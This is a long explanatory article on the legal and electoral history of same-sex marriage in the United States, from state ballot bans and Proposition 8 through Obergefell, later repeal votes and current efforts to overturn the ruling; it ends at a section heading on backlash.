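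Kansas (70 percent) and Texas (76 percent) adopted bans in 2005, and Alabama (81 percent) did so in June 2006. Seven more states followed in November 2006: Tennessee (81 percent), South Carolina (78 percent), Idaho (63 percent), Wisconsin (59 percent), Virginia (57 percent), Colorado (55 percent) and South Dakota (52 percent).

Arizona voters rejected a ban on the same day, with 51.8 percent against. Proposition 107 would have barred civil unions and domestic partnerships as well as same-sex marriage, and its opponents campaigned largely on what unmarried heterosexual couples, many of them retired, stood to lose. Two years later, a measure limited to marriage passed with 56 percent. The 2006 result probably reflected opposition to the broader clause more than support for same-sex marriage.

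Florida voters passed a ban in 2008 with 62 percent of the vote, just above the 60 percent the state requires for an amendment. North Carolina voters passed the last ban in May 2012, with 61 percent. By then 31 states had adopted constitutional bans, counting Hawaii's.

### California: two votes and two rulings

Californians voted twice on the same fourteen words: "Only marriage between a man and a woman is valid or recognized in California." In March 2000, 61 percent approved them as Proposition 22, an initiative sponsored by Pete Knight, a Republican state senator. Proposition 22 was an ordinary statute that courts could strike down, but because voters had enacted it, the legislature could not repeal it without their approval. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger gave that restriction as a reason for vetoing the legislature's first same-sex marriage bill in 2005.

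In February 2004 Gavin Newsom, the mayor of San Francisco, told the county clerk to license same-sex couples without waiting for a court ruling. About 4,000 couples married in a month before the California Supreme Court stopped him. That August the court declared their marriages void because local officials may not disregard a statute based on their own view of the constitution. The question of whether the statute was valid went through the lower courts and returned to the same court as *In re Marriage Cases*.

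On 15 May 2008, the California Supreme Court ruled that the right to marry in the state constitution belongs to same-sex couples too. Chief Justice Ronald George, writing for a majority of four, also applied strict scrutiny to discrimination by sexual orientation, which no state high court had done before. California already had domestic partnerships, so the state was left defending the separate name. George found no compelling reason for it and thought it likely to mark same-sex couples' families as less worthy of respect. He relied partly on the court's own 1948 decision striking down California's ban on interracial marriage, nineteen years before *Loving v. Virginia*.

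The three dissenters objected mainly to the court deciding the question. Justice Marvin Baxter argued that the majority had used the legislature's domestic partnership laws to overturn the definition of marriage that voters had adopted. Justice Carol Corrigan wrote that she personally believed Californians should let same-sex couples call their unions marriages, but that most voters had disagreed and the change was theirs to make.

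By then, opponents had collected the signatures for Proposition 8, which would put the words of Proposition 22 into the constitution. They asked the court to delay its ruling until the November vote, and the court refused. Marriages began on the evening of 16 June, and about 18,000 couples married before the election, so voters were deciding whether to take away a right that couples were already using. Attorney General Jerry Brown gave the measure the ballot title "Eliminates Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry". The measure's sponsors sued to change the title but lost.

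The two sides spent more than $80 million, in roughly equal amounts. Catholic bishops and leaders of the Mormon church backed the measure, and Mormons supplied much of its money and many of its volunteers. One advertisement replayed Newsom telling a crowd that same-sex marriage was coming "whether you like it or not". Others warned that schools would teach young children about same-sex marriage, which the state's superintendent of schools denied in an advertisement against the measure. In mid-September the Field Poll found 38 percent in favour of the measure and 55 percent against. By late October the figures were 44 and 49 percent, and on 4 November the measure passed with 52.2 percent. David Fleischer, an organiser who later studied the campaign against the measure and its polling, concluded that parents with children at home accounted for most of the late shift towards it. That fits the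 emphasis on schools, although polls before a vote on a minority's rights may also understate opposition to those rights.

Even so, support for the fourteen words had fallen by nine points in eight years.

Same-sex couples and several local governments then asked the California Supreme Court to invalidate the measure. They could not argue that it violated the state constitution's equality clause, because it was now part of the same constitution. They argued instead that it was a revision rather than an amendment. Under California law, voters can adopt an amendment by petition, but a revision, which alters the basic framework of government, needs a constitutional convention or a two-thirds vote of the legislature before it goes to the voters.

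In *Strauss v. Horton*, decided on 26 May 2009, the court held by six votes to one that Proposition 8 was an amendment rather than a revision. George again wrote the majority opinion, reasoning that the measure reserved the word "marriage" for opposite-sex couples but left same-sex couples' other rights intact, and that it did not change the structure of government. Justice Carlos Moreno dissented, arguing that equal protection exists to restrain majorities, so letting a bare majority withdraw part of it from one minority changes the constitution fundamentally. George's reasoning fits the earlier cases on revisions, which had mostly concerned how government works, but it also means that California's constitution gave minorities little protection against a well-funded petition.

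All seven justices agreed that the 18,000 existing same-sex marriages remained valid. New laws normally apply only to the future unless their text clearly provides otherwise, and the fourteen words of Proposition 8 did not. The couples had also married relying on a final ruling of the state's highest court. From that decision until June 2013, when a federal judgment against Proposition 8 took effect, these couples remained married while California's constitution barred other same-sex couples from marrying.

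### The first votes in favour

On 3 November 2009, 53 percent of Maine voters voted to repeal a same-sex marriage statute that their legislature had passed that spring. The same day, 53 percent of voters in Washington State approved a law giving registered domestic partners all the state-law rights of marriage. Both results fit the 2004 exit poll, in which a majority supported some legal status for same-sex couples but only a minority supported marriage.

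Supporters in Maine tried again by petition, the first time advocates of same-sex marriage had put the question on a statewide ballot themselves. About 53 percent voted in favour on 6 November 2012. Legislators in Maryland and Washington had passed same-sex marriage laws earlier that year, and opponents forced referendums on both. Voters approved the laws with 52.4 percent of the vote in Maryland and 53.7 percent in Washington. In Minnesota about 52 percent rejected a constitutional ban, although a state statute still limited marriage to a man and a woman.

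These were narrow victories in states that President Obama also won, and they came six months after North Carolina's 61 percent vote for a ban. Maine is the most informative case because its electorate voted on nearly the same question twice, and support rose by between five and six points in three years. That could reflect changed minds, a larger turnout in a presidential year or a better campaign, and the vote totals alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

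### Repealing the bans

Federal rulings made the remaining bans unenforceable by June 2015, but they left the text in state constitutions. Five states have since voted to remove it.

| State | Year of ban | Percent for the ban | Year of repeal | Percent for repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 2002 | 67 | 2020 | 62 |
| California | 2008 | 52 | 2024 | 63 |
| Colorado | 2006 | 55 | 2024 | 64 |
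| Hawaii | 1998 | 71 | 2024 | 56 |
| Virginia | 2006 | 57 | 2026 | 58 |

Nevada's measure required the state to recognise marriages regardless of gender and let clergy refuse to perform them. Fears that the US Supreme Court might overturn *Obergefell* gave the later campaigns a practical purpose. In 2022 the Court overruled its abortion precedents, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that it should also reconsider *Obergefell*. Hawaii's repeal came closest to failing, because the state counts blank ballots against a constitutional amendment and only 51 percent of all ballots were marked yes. Some voters had trouble with a question that asked them to "repeal the legislature's authority to reserve marriage", so a few probably voted against their own intentions.

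Virginia's repeal took longer because an amendment must pass the legislature twice, with an election in between. Legislators approved one in 2021, but Republicans won the House of Delegates that autumn and a subcommittee blocked it in 2022. A 2021 survey by the Public Religion Research Institute had found that 71 percent of Virginians supported same-sex marriage. Chris Head, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, suggested that the repeal might have passed if it had not also made marriage a right. The legislature approved another amendment that included this right in 2025 and again in early 2026.

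In *Proposed Constitutional Amendment, Question 2*, the Virginia Department of Elections told voters that the 2006 ban would become enforceable again if the Supreme Court reversed itself. On 3 November 2026, 57.89 percent voted yes on the amendment; in 2006, 57.06 percent had voted for the ban. The blog Off on a Tangent, which relays state data, gives the 2026 figure in *November 2026 General Election* (2026), based on the count of 15 November with all precincts reporting. The department's *Results* page still listed the election as unofficial in mid-November, and the State Board of Elections had until 7 December to certify it.

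Woods (2026), in *Voter turnout for Virginia constitutional amendments transcended partisanship*, reports that the marriage amendment won across party lines, as did amendments on reproductive rights and voting rights. The vote totals do not establish this for marriage. The amendment ran almost four points behind Mark Warner, the Democratic senator, who won 61.6 percent on the same ballot, so it could have passed on Democratic votes alone. Support ranged from 87 percent in Charlottesville, a university city, to about 15 percent in rural Buchanan County. Woods interviewed a couple, Rachel Leyco and Jenn Jackson, who had gone out of state so that Leyco could adopt children conceived with her eggs and carried by Jackson. They described the result as a sigh of relief.

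The amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027. After that, 26 states will still have unenforceable bans in their constitutions, according to *State constitutions with same-sex marriage restrictions after Virginia vote* (McFall, 2026).

### Whether direct votes are worse for minorities

The marriage votes revived an older argument about direct democracy. In *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote*, Gamble (1997) examined more than three decades of initiatives and popular referendums on housing, school desegregation, gay rights, official English and AIDS policy. Voters approved over three-quarters of the measures that restricted civil rights, compared with about a third of all substantive measures that reached the ballot by petition. Gamble argues that representative government filters public hostility through bargaining and debate, which popular votes bypass.

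A high loss rate does not prove that the popular vote caused the losses. People who pay for a petition usually expect to win, and a legislature facing the same public might have made the same decision. Haider-Markel, Querze and Lindaman tested this in 2007 by comparing votes on gay rights with decisions in state legislatures. As *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* (Donovan and Tolbert 2013) summarises the work, gay people lost more often than they won at the ballot box, but legislatures also decided against them most of the time. The bans of 2004 also suggest that the opposition did not come only from voters, since legislators put seven of the thirteen on the ballot.

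In *Bypassing the Representational Filter?* (2021), Daniel Lewis compared proposals against minorities, including both ordinary bills and ballot measures, in states with and without direct legislation. He found that such proposals were more likely to become law where voters could legislate directly. Lax and Phillips, however, had found in 2009 that direct democracy made no significant difference to whether states adopted gay rights policies. The two results can be reconciled because Lewis studied restrictions while Lax and Phillips studied mostly protective laws, and a petition can speed up a ban without making an anti-discrimination law less likely.

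Evidence about race and ethnicity is just as divided. In California, Hajnal, Gerber and Louch found that Latino, Asian American and Black voters were on the winning side of most initiatives, and concluded that critics had overstated the harm. But according to a summary of the study by the Public Policy Institute of California, on initiatives about illegal immigration, affirmative action and bilingual education, white voters were on the winning side nearly 64 percent of the time, Black voters 57 percent, Asian American voters 48 percent and Latino voters 32 percent. Those few initiatives matter more to a claim about minority rights than the many about taxes or bonds. In a newspaper piece, Dyck and Lascher counted fifteen California initiatives between 1946 and 2016 that aimed to restrict minorities' rights and one that aimed to expand civil rights.

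Defenders of direct democracy can fairly reply that legislatures passed almost all the South's segregation laws and that elected officials interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. The economist John Matsusaka made both points in a 2005 review and found no convincing evidence that direct democracy undermines minority rights. A primer from the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government reaches much the same conclusion.

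Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner quote Matsusaka in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, but their evidence goes against him. Many Swiss municipalities decided immigrants' citizenship applications by popular vote until court rulings forced them to hand the decisions to elected politicians. Across about 1,400 municipalities, naturalisation rates rose by about 60 percent after the switch. This is stronger causal evidence than any comparison of American states, because the courts imposed the change and the researchers could follow the same places before and after it. But the Swiss politicians were deciding on individual applicants and had to give reasons that a court could review. An American legislature voting on a general marriage law faces less pressure to justify its decision in this way.

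A campaign might also do harm whatever the result. Donovan and Tolbert used surveys that interviewed the same people before and after the 2004 campaigns, and found that religious people in states that voted on marriage felt less warmly toward gay men and lesbians afterwards. They suggest that even a mildly worded campaign gives voters negative information about a group, because sponsors have to explain why the measure is needed. Since the surveys interviewed the same people twice, the change cannot be explained by states with bans having been more hostile to begin with, but religious people in those states may already have been moving in a different direction. The effect also depended on religion, so it does not show that the campaigns turned whole states against gay people.

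### Mental health under bans and campaigns

The best-known study of the bans and health, by Mark Hatzenbuehler and colleagues in 2010, used a federal survey that interviewed 34,653 adults in 2001–2002 and again in 2004–2005. Some states adopted constitutional bans on same-sex marriage between the interviews. Among lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents in those states, mood disorders rose by 37 percent, alcohol use disorders rose by 42 percent, and generalised anxiety disorder more than tripled. The researchers found no significant rise among lesbian, gay and bisexual people in other states, and no rise of the same size among heterosexuals in the states with bans.

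These comparisons make it less likely that the increases came from a national trend among gay people or a local event that affected everyone. But the sample included fewer than 600 lesbian, gay and bisexual people nationwide, and generalised anxiety disorder was uncommon at the start, so the exact size of the increases is uncertain, and the finding that anxiety rose is more credible than the estimate of how much it rose.

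Sharon Rostosky and colleagues surveyed 1,552 lesbian, gay and bisexual adults online after the November 2006 elections. Those in states that had just passed a ban reported more distress and more exposure to negative messages about gay people than those elsewhere. The respondents were volunteers, and people upset by the campaign may have been more willing to take part. Because the researchers surveyed people only once, they also had no measure of distress before the vote.

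Other studies reached similar results. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage* (Drabble, Wootton and colleagues, 2021) reports that research has linked both state bans and pending votes on them to higher rates of distress and alcohol use disorders. Research on Australia's 2017 postal vote found better health and life satisfaction among gay and bisexual people in areas where most people had voted yes. This result is harder to interpret, because gay people are probably better off in a friendly district with or without a vote.

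Drabble and colleagues also reviewed 59 studies of how marriage rights affected sexual minority adults. More than half were purely qualitative, based largely on people's own accounts, and most of the studies that reported race had mainly white participants. Participants, including unmarried people, often described greater social acceptance, but many still faced stigma after the law changed. Some of the health evidence suggests that men gained more than women, for whom the results are weaker.

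Researchers cannot assign bans to states at random, and a ban usually came with months of advertising and a public count of how many neighbours supported it. Studies that compare states before and after a vote can show that distress rose around that time, but they cannot easily separate the effect of the law from that of the campaign. This distinction matters to people deciding whether to hold a referendum, because if the advertising causes the distress, a campaign could hurt same-sex couples even if they win.

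## The case for leaving marriage to voters, and the federal rulings that rejected it

A federal ruling under the US Constitution could override the state bans that voters had adopted. But because a loss in the US Supreme Court would have applied nationwide, the main gay legal organisations avoided federal challenges to state marriage laws for years. In May 2009 two lawyers from outside the movement, Theodore Olson and David Boies, went ahead without them and challenged California's Proposition 8.

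### Proposition 8 on trial

Olson and Boies represented two couples whom county clerks had refused marriage licences: Kristin Perry and Sandra Stier, and Paul Katami and Jeffrey Zarrillo. California's governor and attorney general would not defend Proposition 8, so its sponsors did. Judge Vaughn Walker wanted evidence on the factual claims behind it, and in January 2010 he heard twelve days of testimony in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*.

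The couples' lawyers called nine experts and eight other witnesses. The sponsors called two witnesses. Kenneth Miller, a political scientist, testified that gay people had considerable political power. David Blankenhorn, who ran a think tank on the family, testified that same-sex marriage would weaken an institution meant to join children to their biological parents. Under cross-examination he agreed that it would probably benefit same-sex couples and their children, and in 2012 he publicly dropped his opposition. The sponsors had withdrawn four other experts, saying these experts feared for their safety if the trial was recorded.

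Walker struck down Proposition 8 on 4 August 2010, holding that it violated the Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses of the Fourteenth Amendment. He made eighty findings of fact, including that letting same-sex couples marry would not affect how many opposite-sex couples married, divorced or had children outside marriage. He called the majority vote for the measure irrelevant. The record behind his findings was lopsided because the measure's sponsors offered little evidence and mainly argued that the rational basis test did not require any.

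An appeals court affirmed the judgment in 2012 on the narrower ground that California had allowed same-sex couples to marry and voters had then taken away the name of marriage without a legitimate reason. The US Supreme Court did not decide that question. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, it held by five votes to four on 26 June 2013 that the measure's sponsors had no standing to appeal. Walker's order had not harmed them personally, and wanting a law enforced is not enough to bring a case in federal court. Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that voters use initiatives to get around their officials, and that officials gain a veto over initiatives if they can end a case by declining to defend them. His objection has some force whatever one thinks of Proposition 8. About seven million Californians had voted for the measure, and one trial judge struck it down in a ruling that no higher court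 reviewed in a binding decision.

### *Windsor* and the rulings that followed

The Court decided *United States v. Windsor* the same day. Edith Windsor had married Thea Spyer in Canada in 2007, and New York recognised the marriage. When Spyer died in 2009, the federal government charged Windsor $363,053 in estate tax that she would not have owed if Spyer had been a man. The Court voted five to four to strike down section 3 of the Defense of Marriage Act, which had denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages.

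Kennedy's majority opinion argued that Congress had departed from the tradition of letting states define marriage, and that the Act demeaned couples whom a state had chosen to marry and humiliated the children they were raising. The argument from tradition would support leaving each state to decide, but the argument about harm to families could also be used against state bans. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, stressed the states' traditional role. Justice Antonin Scalia, also dissenting, predicted that judges would use the argument about harm against the states, and he rewrote passages of the majority opinion to show how easily they could do it.

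Most lower courts ruled against state bans on same-sex marriage, as Scalia had predicted. In December 2013 a federal judge struck down Utah's ban, citing Scalia's dissent, and more than a thousand couples married there before the Supreme Court suspended the ruling. Four appeals courts ruled for same-sex couples the next year.

| Appeals court | States in the cases | Date in 2014 | Main reasoning |
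|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit | Utah, Oklahoma | 25 June, 18 July | Fundamental right to marry |
| Fourth Circuit | Virginia | 28 July | Fundamental right to marry |
| Seventh Circuit | Indiana, Wisconsin | 4 September | Equal protection: the exclusion was irrational |
| Ninth Circuit | Idaho, Nevada | 7 October | Equal protection: heightened scrutiny for sexual orientation |

On 6 October the Supreme Court declined to review the first three appeals courts' rulings, which let marriages begin in the states concerned. On 6 November a fifth appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, disagreed with the others. In *DeBoer v. Snyder* (2014), Judge Jeffrey Sutton and one colleague upheld the marriage laws of Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, which sixteen couples had challenged. Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey dissented. The conflict between appeals courts gave the Supreme Court a reason to take the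 question it had just turned down, and Daughtrey wondered in her dissent whether her colleagues had ruled as they did to prompt that review.

### The holding in *Obergefell*

James Obergefell and John Arthur had lived together in Ohio for about two decades when Arthur developed ALS, a fatal nerve disease. They flew to Maryland in 2013 and married in a medical transport plane on the tarmac, because Arthur could hardly be moved. He died three months later, and Ohio law did not allow his death certificate to name Obergefell as his spouse.

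In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), Kennedy wrote for five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that states must license same-sex marriages and recognise those from other states. He based the decision on two clauses of the Fourteenth Amendment.

The first was the Due Process Clause, which the Court had long read as protecting some liberties that the Constitution does not list. Its earlier decisions treated marriage as one of them, and Kennedy drew four reasons from those decisions:

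- Choosing whom to marry is part of personal autonomy.
- Marriage supports a union of two people unlike any other in importance to them.
- It safeguards children and families.
- It is a foundation of social order, to which states attach many benefits.

Each reason, he argued, applies equally to same-sex couples.

Kennedy also relied on the Equal Protection Clause, holding that the state laws were unequal because they denied same-sex couples a fundamental right and all the benefits that came with it. He did not say which level of scrutiny applied, though the Iowa court had carefully done so. Roberts complained that this part of the opinion was hard to follow and did not show how the clause added anything. That criticism seems fair, since Kennedy's equality argument depends on the right he had already found under the Due Process Clause.

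### Whether the Constitution is silent

The argument for letting voters decide begins with the text of the Constitution, which does not mention marriage. Sutton noted that nobody in the case claimed that the people who adopted the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868 thought it would change who could marry. Scalia considered that 1868 understanding decisive, because every state then limited marriage to a man and a woman and no one doubted that states could do so. On this view, the Constitution is an agreement with the public that only the public can change, by amendment.

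Daughtrey replied that the people who adopted the Fourteenth Amendment had not expected it to end school segregation or bans on interracial marriage either. Kennedy answered that they chose general words because they did not claim to know the full extent of liberty. He wrote of injustice that "we may not always see it in our own times."

The Constitution's silence on same-sex marriage cannot settle the matter by itself, because the text does not mention a right to marry either, and Roberts accepted that the Constitution protects one. His better argument was about what that right covers. The Court had struck down bans on marriage between races, by fathers behind on child support and by most prisoners, but in all those cases it had assumed that marriage was between a man and a woman. Roberts argued that removing those barriers did not change what marriage was. Kennedy responded that the Court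 in *Loving v. Virginia* had asked about the right to marry, not about a right to interracial marriage. He added that if past practice defined a right, people whom the law had always excluded could never claim it.

The outcome depended on how broadly a judge described the right, as it had in Hawaii and Alaska. The dissenters relied on *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), in which the Court rejected a right to assisted suicide and required rights not listed in the Constitution to be deeply rooted in the nation's history. Roberts thought judges needed that limit to keep from enforcing their own preferences. He cited *Dred Scott* (1857), which protected slaveholders' supposed property rights, and *Lochner v. New York* (1905), which struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. He and Sutton also asked why a right based on autonomy and commitment should stop at two people. Kennedy referred repeatedly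 to couples but did not answer the question.

### Who should settle a moral dispute

Sutton accepted in his ruling that same-sex couples can love each other and raise children as well as anyone else, and that the bans deprived them of status and practical benefits. He expected same-sex marriage to prevail eventually. But he denied that three judges, "just two of us in truth," should make the choice for 32 million people.

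Roberts took the same position in *Obergefell*. "Five lawyers have closed the debate," he wrote, adding that judges can say what the law is but not what it should be. Scalia claimed to care little what the law said about marriage: "It is of overwhelming importance, however, who it is that rules me." He described his colleagues as unrepresentative of the country, since all had studied law at Harvard or Yale and none was an evangelical Christian. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the couples had not lost any liberty. He said they could live together, hold ceremonies and raise children without interference, and wanted recognition and benefits from the state.

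Daughtrey thought her colleagues had discussed democracy instead of the real question, and she did not see the plaintiffs as campaigners who should have been winning votes. April DeBoer and Jayne Rowse, two Michigan nurses, were raising three adopted children, at least two of them with special needs. Michigan let married couples adopt jointly but not unmarried ones, so each child had only one legal parent. If that parent died, the other woman had no legal right to keep the child.

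Their case had also gone to trial, in early 2014. Psychologist David Brodzinsky testified that the quality of parenting matters far more to children than the parents' sex. Michigan answered with three studies. Sociologist Mark Regnerus had found worse outcomes among adults who reported a parent in a same-sex relationship, but many of those adults had lived through the break-up of a heterosexual marriage. Economist Douglas Allen acknowledged a similar problem in his study of school graduation. The trial judge found the state's experts largely unbelievable and struck down the ban.

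Sutton considered the trial irrelevant because he too applied the rational basis test, which required only a plausible reason for the bans. He offered two reasons. A state may reward couples for staying together if they can conceive by accident, and it may wait to see how a new definition of marriage works elsewhere. Michigan's voters had approved their ban in 2004, about a year after *Goodridge*. He refused to infer prejudice from their votes, since 2.7 million people would have had many motives, surely including concern that courts would take over the question. Daughtrey answered that a law can be unconstitutional because it rests on a general discomfort with a group, even if no individual voter was hostile.

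Kennedy replied to the argument from democracy that people whose rights a law violates need not wait for a legislature to act. He quoted *West Virginia Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Court barred schools from forcing pupils to salute the flag and wrote that fundamental rights "depend on the outcome of no elections." Walker had quoted the same passage against Proposition 8. The dissenters also accepted that some rights are beyond the reach of voters, but they denied that same-sex marriage was one of them. The *Barnette* passage therefore applies once a court has found a fundamental right, but it does not help the court decide whether that right exists.

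### Whether losers accept votes more readily than rulings

Both Sutton and Roberts thought same-sex couples would be better off winning at the polls. Sutton wrote that the plaintiffs deserved "earned victories through initiatives and legislation and the greater acceptance that comes with them." He hoped for a process in which "the people, gay and straight alike, become the heroes of their own stories." Roberts argued that people who lose a fair vote know that they had their say and can try again, whereas "closing debate tends to close minds." He quoted a 1985 article in which Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had joined the majority against him, criticised the Court's abortion ruling for provoking conflict when legislatures were already changing the law.

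Roberts noted that every state that had adopted same-sex marriage democratically had included some accommodation for religious practice, a compromise that a court could not write. He foresaw disputes over married student housing at religious colleges and over religious adoption agencies. Justice Samuel Alito warned in his own dissent that people who held to the older view of marriage would risk being treated as bigots. Kennedy called that view decent and honourable and noted that the First Amendment protects those who teach it. Roberts found this hard to reconcile with Kennedy's statement that laws based on the view demean same-sex couples.

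The prediction about acceptance is empirical, but neither judge offered much evidence for it. The marriage votes gave it mixed support. Couples who lost on Proposition 8 went to court within months, and opponents of Maine's statute forced a referendum before it could take effect. Neither group was reconciled to its loss, but both still had a way to try again, which is the part of Roberts's argument that the record best supports.

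Kennedy's main objection was that waiting would harm people. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) the Court had upheld a law against gay sex, and it did not overrule that decision for seventeen years. People suffered in the meantime, he wrote, and a later ruling could not always repair the injury. Arthur had died before his case reached the Court, so a future referendum could not have helped him.

### Whether the states were changing anyway

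Sutton counted nineteen states, with nearly 45 percent of the population, that had opened marriage to same-sex couples in eleven years. He doubted that a group winning so often needed judges to protect it. Daughtrey pointed out that nine of the nineteen had done so because of court rulings, which makes those nine weak evidence for leaving the matter to politics. In *Obergefell*, Roberts counted more carefully, finding that voters or legislators had changed the law in eleven states and the District of Columbia.

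The constitutional bans also made further change much harder in some states than in others. Supporters in Ohio had collected nearly twice the signatures they needed for a ballot measure in 2014 and then chose to wait. In Tennessee, an amendment must pass one legislature by a simple majority and the next by two-thirds, and then goes to voters only in a year with an election for governor. Sutton's faith in the political process was more realistic for Ohio than for Tennessee, though he treated the two states alike in his ruling.

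He also argued that a constitution whose meaning evolves should follow society's values rather than those of judges. He noted that without federal rulings, 31 states would still have had the traditional definition, compared with the 13 that still banned sodomy when the Supreme Court struck down such laws in 2003. Daughtrey counted 35 states with same-sex marriage, including those where federal rulings had taken effect or soon would. That was close to the 34 that had allowed interracial marriage when the Court decided *Loving*. She also recalled that the federal government had once asked the Court to wait for the Equal Rights Amendment before looking more closely at sex discrimination, and that the amendment then failed.

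### Predicted harm to other marriages

The states told the Supreme Court that fewer men and women would marry if the law stopped linking marriage to procreation, a prediction that researchers could check. Kennedy found no foundation for it and thought it unrealistic that a man and a woman would decide against marrying because same-sex couples could. Similar warnings had followed *Goodridge*. Mitt Romney, then governor of Massachusetts, told Congress that same-sex marriage might affect children's development "and thereby future society as a whole," in testimony quoted in Good Morning America's *20 years of marriage rights for same-sex couples*.

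Early research was reassuring but had little data on same-sex marriage. In 2009 Laura Langbein and Mark Yost compared states using data up to 2004 and found no harm to rates of marriage or divorce. But Massachusetts had allowed same-sex marriage only since May 2004, so the study mostly tested civil unions and similar laws. Alexis Dinno and Chelsea Whitney extended the comparison to 2009, when only a handful of states had same-sex marriage, and again found no fall in marriages between men and women.

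In 2024, RAND, a research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles published a much larger review, *Twenty Years of Legal Marriage for Same-Sex Couples in the United States*, by Benjamin Karney and colleagues. They examined nearly 100 studies, according to Axios' *Study* (2024), and ran new analyses. One of the researchers explains the method in Why Marriage Matters' *The results are in, and same-sex marriage was a win for children*, an article on a campaign website. Because states changed their laws at different times before 2015, researchers could compare trends in states that had made the change with trends in those that had not.

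After a state opened marriage to same-sex couples, new marriages rose by about 10 percent overall and by 1 to 2 percent among opposite-sex couples. Karney and colleagues found no consistent increase in divorce or in the number of unmarried opposite-sex couples living together. High school seniors' attitudes to marriage, if they changed at all, became slightly more favourable. In RAND's announcement, *Same-sex marriage has caused no harms to different-sex couples* (2024), the economist Melanie Zaber suggests that the publicity may have given marriage "renewed salience" among the public.

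This is good evidence against the prediction that men and women would soon stop marrying. The small rise among opposite-sex couples is less certain, since other changes in the states that acted early could explain it. Comparing states would also miss a slow change in what Americans everywhere think marriage is for, because it would affect all states together, and after June 2015 there were no states left without same-sex marriage. Sutton's remark that nobody yet knew the long-term effects is therefore harder to refute than the states' forecast, but it is a weaker reason for keeping a ban, because a state could say the same about almost any social change. Roberts's argument does not depend on harm, since he would have let voters decide either way.

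### Congress and the Respect for Marriage Act

Congress prepared for the possibility that the Court might reverse itself. After the abortion ruling of 2022, it passed the Respect for Marriage Act with votes from 39 Republicans in the House and twelve in the Senate. President Biden signed it that December. The Act repealed the Defense of Marriage Act and replaced it with nearly opposite rules:

- **Federal recognition.** The federal government must treat two people as married if their marriage was valid where and when they entered it.
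- **Recognition between states.** State officials may not refuse to honour another state's marriage because of the spouses' sex, race, ethnicity or national origin. The US attorney general and anyone harmed by a refusal can sue.
- **Religious bodies.** Churches and other religious non-profits do not have to provide services, goods or facilities for a wedding, and the Act does not affect their tax exemptions.

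The Act does not require any state to license same-sex marriages; that requirement comes from *Obergefell*. If the Supreme Court overruled *Obergefell*, a state could enforce its old ban by refusing new licences, but it would still have to recognise couples who married in another state. Couples who could not afford to travel to marry would lose the most. Couples already married would keep federal recognition, because under the Act it depends on the law in force when they married. The Act protects religious organisations in disputes over weddings but leaves most disputes involving individual believers to other laws, so Congress settled only part of what Roberts had wanted legislators to settle.

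### Kim Davis's petition

After *Obergefell*, Kim Davis, the clerk of Rowan County, Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone because she believed that putting her name on a same-sex couple's licence would violate her faith. A federal judge jailed her for several days in September 2015 for defying an order to resume. David Ermold and David Moore, a couple she had turned away, sued her, and in 2023 a jury awarded them $50,000 each.

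Davis appealed, arguing that her religious freedom protected her from having to pay. In 2025 her lawyers asked the US Supreme Court to consider that defence and to overrule *Obergefell*. The Court refused to hear the case on 10 November 2025, without explanation or recorded dissent. Only two of the five justices in the *Obergefell* majority were still on the bench, compared with three of the four dissenters.

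By refusing the case, the Court left *Obergefell* in place but did not endorse it. Sutton had made the same point about the Court's refusals in October 2014: "A decision not to decide is a decision not to decide." The case also suited Davis's purpose poorly, because she was a public official contesting damages, and the justices could have ruled on her religious defence without addressing the right to marry. A state that refused licences outright would raise the question more directly.

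### The campaign to overturn *Obergefell*

Opponents of the ruling have kept looking for such a case. In *Obergefell v. Hodges Should Be Overturned* (Miller, 2026), Felix Miller calls the decision one of the "most egregious examples of judicial activism in modern history." His complaint is close to the one Roberts made, and it now has more legal support because the Court's 2022 abortion ruling relied on the history-based test from *Glucksberg* that Roberts had accused the *Obergefell* majority of discarding. But Alito, who wrote the abortion ruling, also wrote that it should not cast doubt on precedents unrelated to abortion. Defenders of *Obergefell* can cite that statement, along with the hundreds of thousands of couples who have since married in reliance on the decision.

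Katy Faust makes a different case through Them Before Us, the group she founded, which argues that children's claim to their own mother and father should come before adults' wishes. "Obergefell is next," she told a conference of Christian conservatives in September 2026, and The Christian Post's *'Obergefell is next'* (2026) reports that she is looking to the Supreme Court for the next battle. Biblical Recorder's *Laboring for the overturning of Obergefell* (2026), an opinion article in a Baptist newspaper, also urges Christians to work for a reversal, while acknowledging that most Americans favour same-sex marriage.

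Faust's and Miller's arguments would lead to different conclusions if the Court overruled *Obergefell*. Someone who objects only to judges deciding the question should accept a state's vote for same-sex marriage, such as Virginia's in 2026. But someone who believes the law should favour a child's own mother and father would still have reason to oppose same-sex marriage, and would have to persuade voters or legislators state by state.

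Critics claimed that the Greater Than campaign, which seeks to overturn *Obergefell*, was dividing the right before the 2026 midterm elections. *Is the Campaign Against Gay Marriage Dividing the Right?* (O'Neil, 2026) reports that the campaign answered with a poll that it said showed no such split. A campaign's own poll is weak evidence, though Gallup's polling suggests that most Republicans opposed same-sex marriage by then. Supporters of the ruling see the campaign as part of a wider attempt to roll back legal protections, as does The Advocate's *Marriage equality turns 11 as conservatives renew their attacks* (2026).

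## The case that early court victories set the cause back

Some people who favoured same-sex marriage shared Chief Justice Roberts's view that rulings harden opposition. Michael Klarman, a legal historian at Harvard, and Gerald Rosenberg, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, developed the argument most fully. Both argued that the rulings in Hawaii, Vermont and Massachusetts came before the public was ready and led to laws worse than those they replaced. They wrote mainly about countermobilization, organised political action by opponents, which can change laws and elections even if nobody changes their mind about same-sex marriage.

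### How a ruling could backfire

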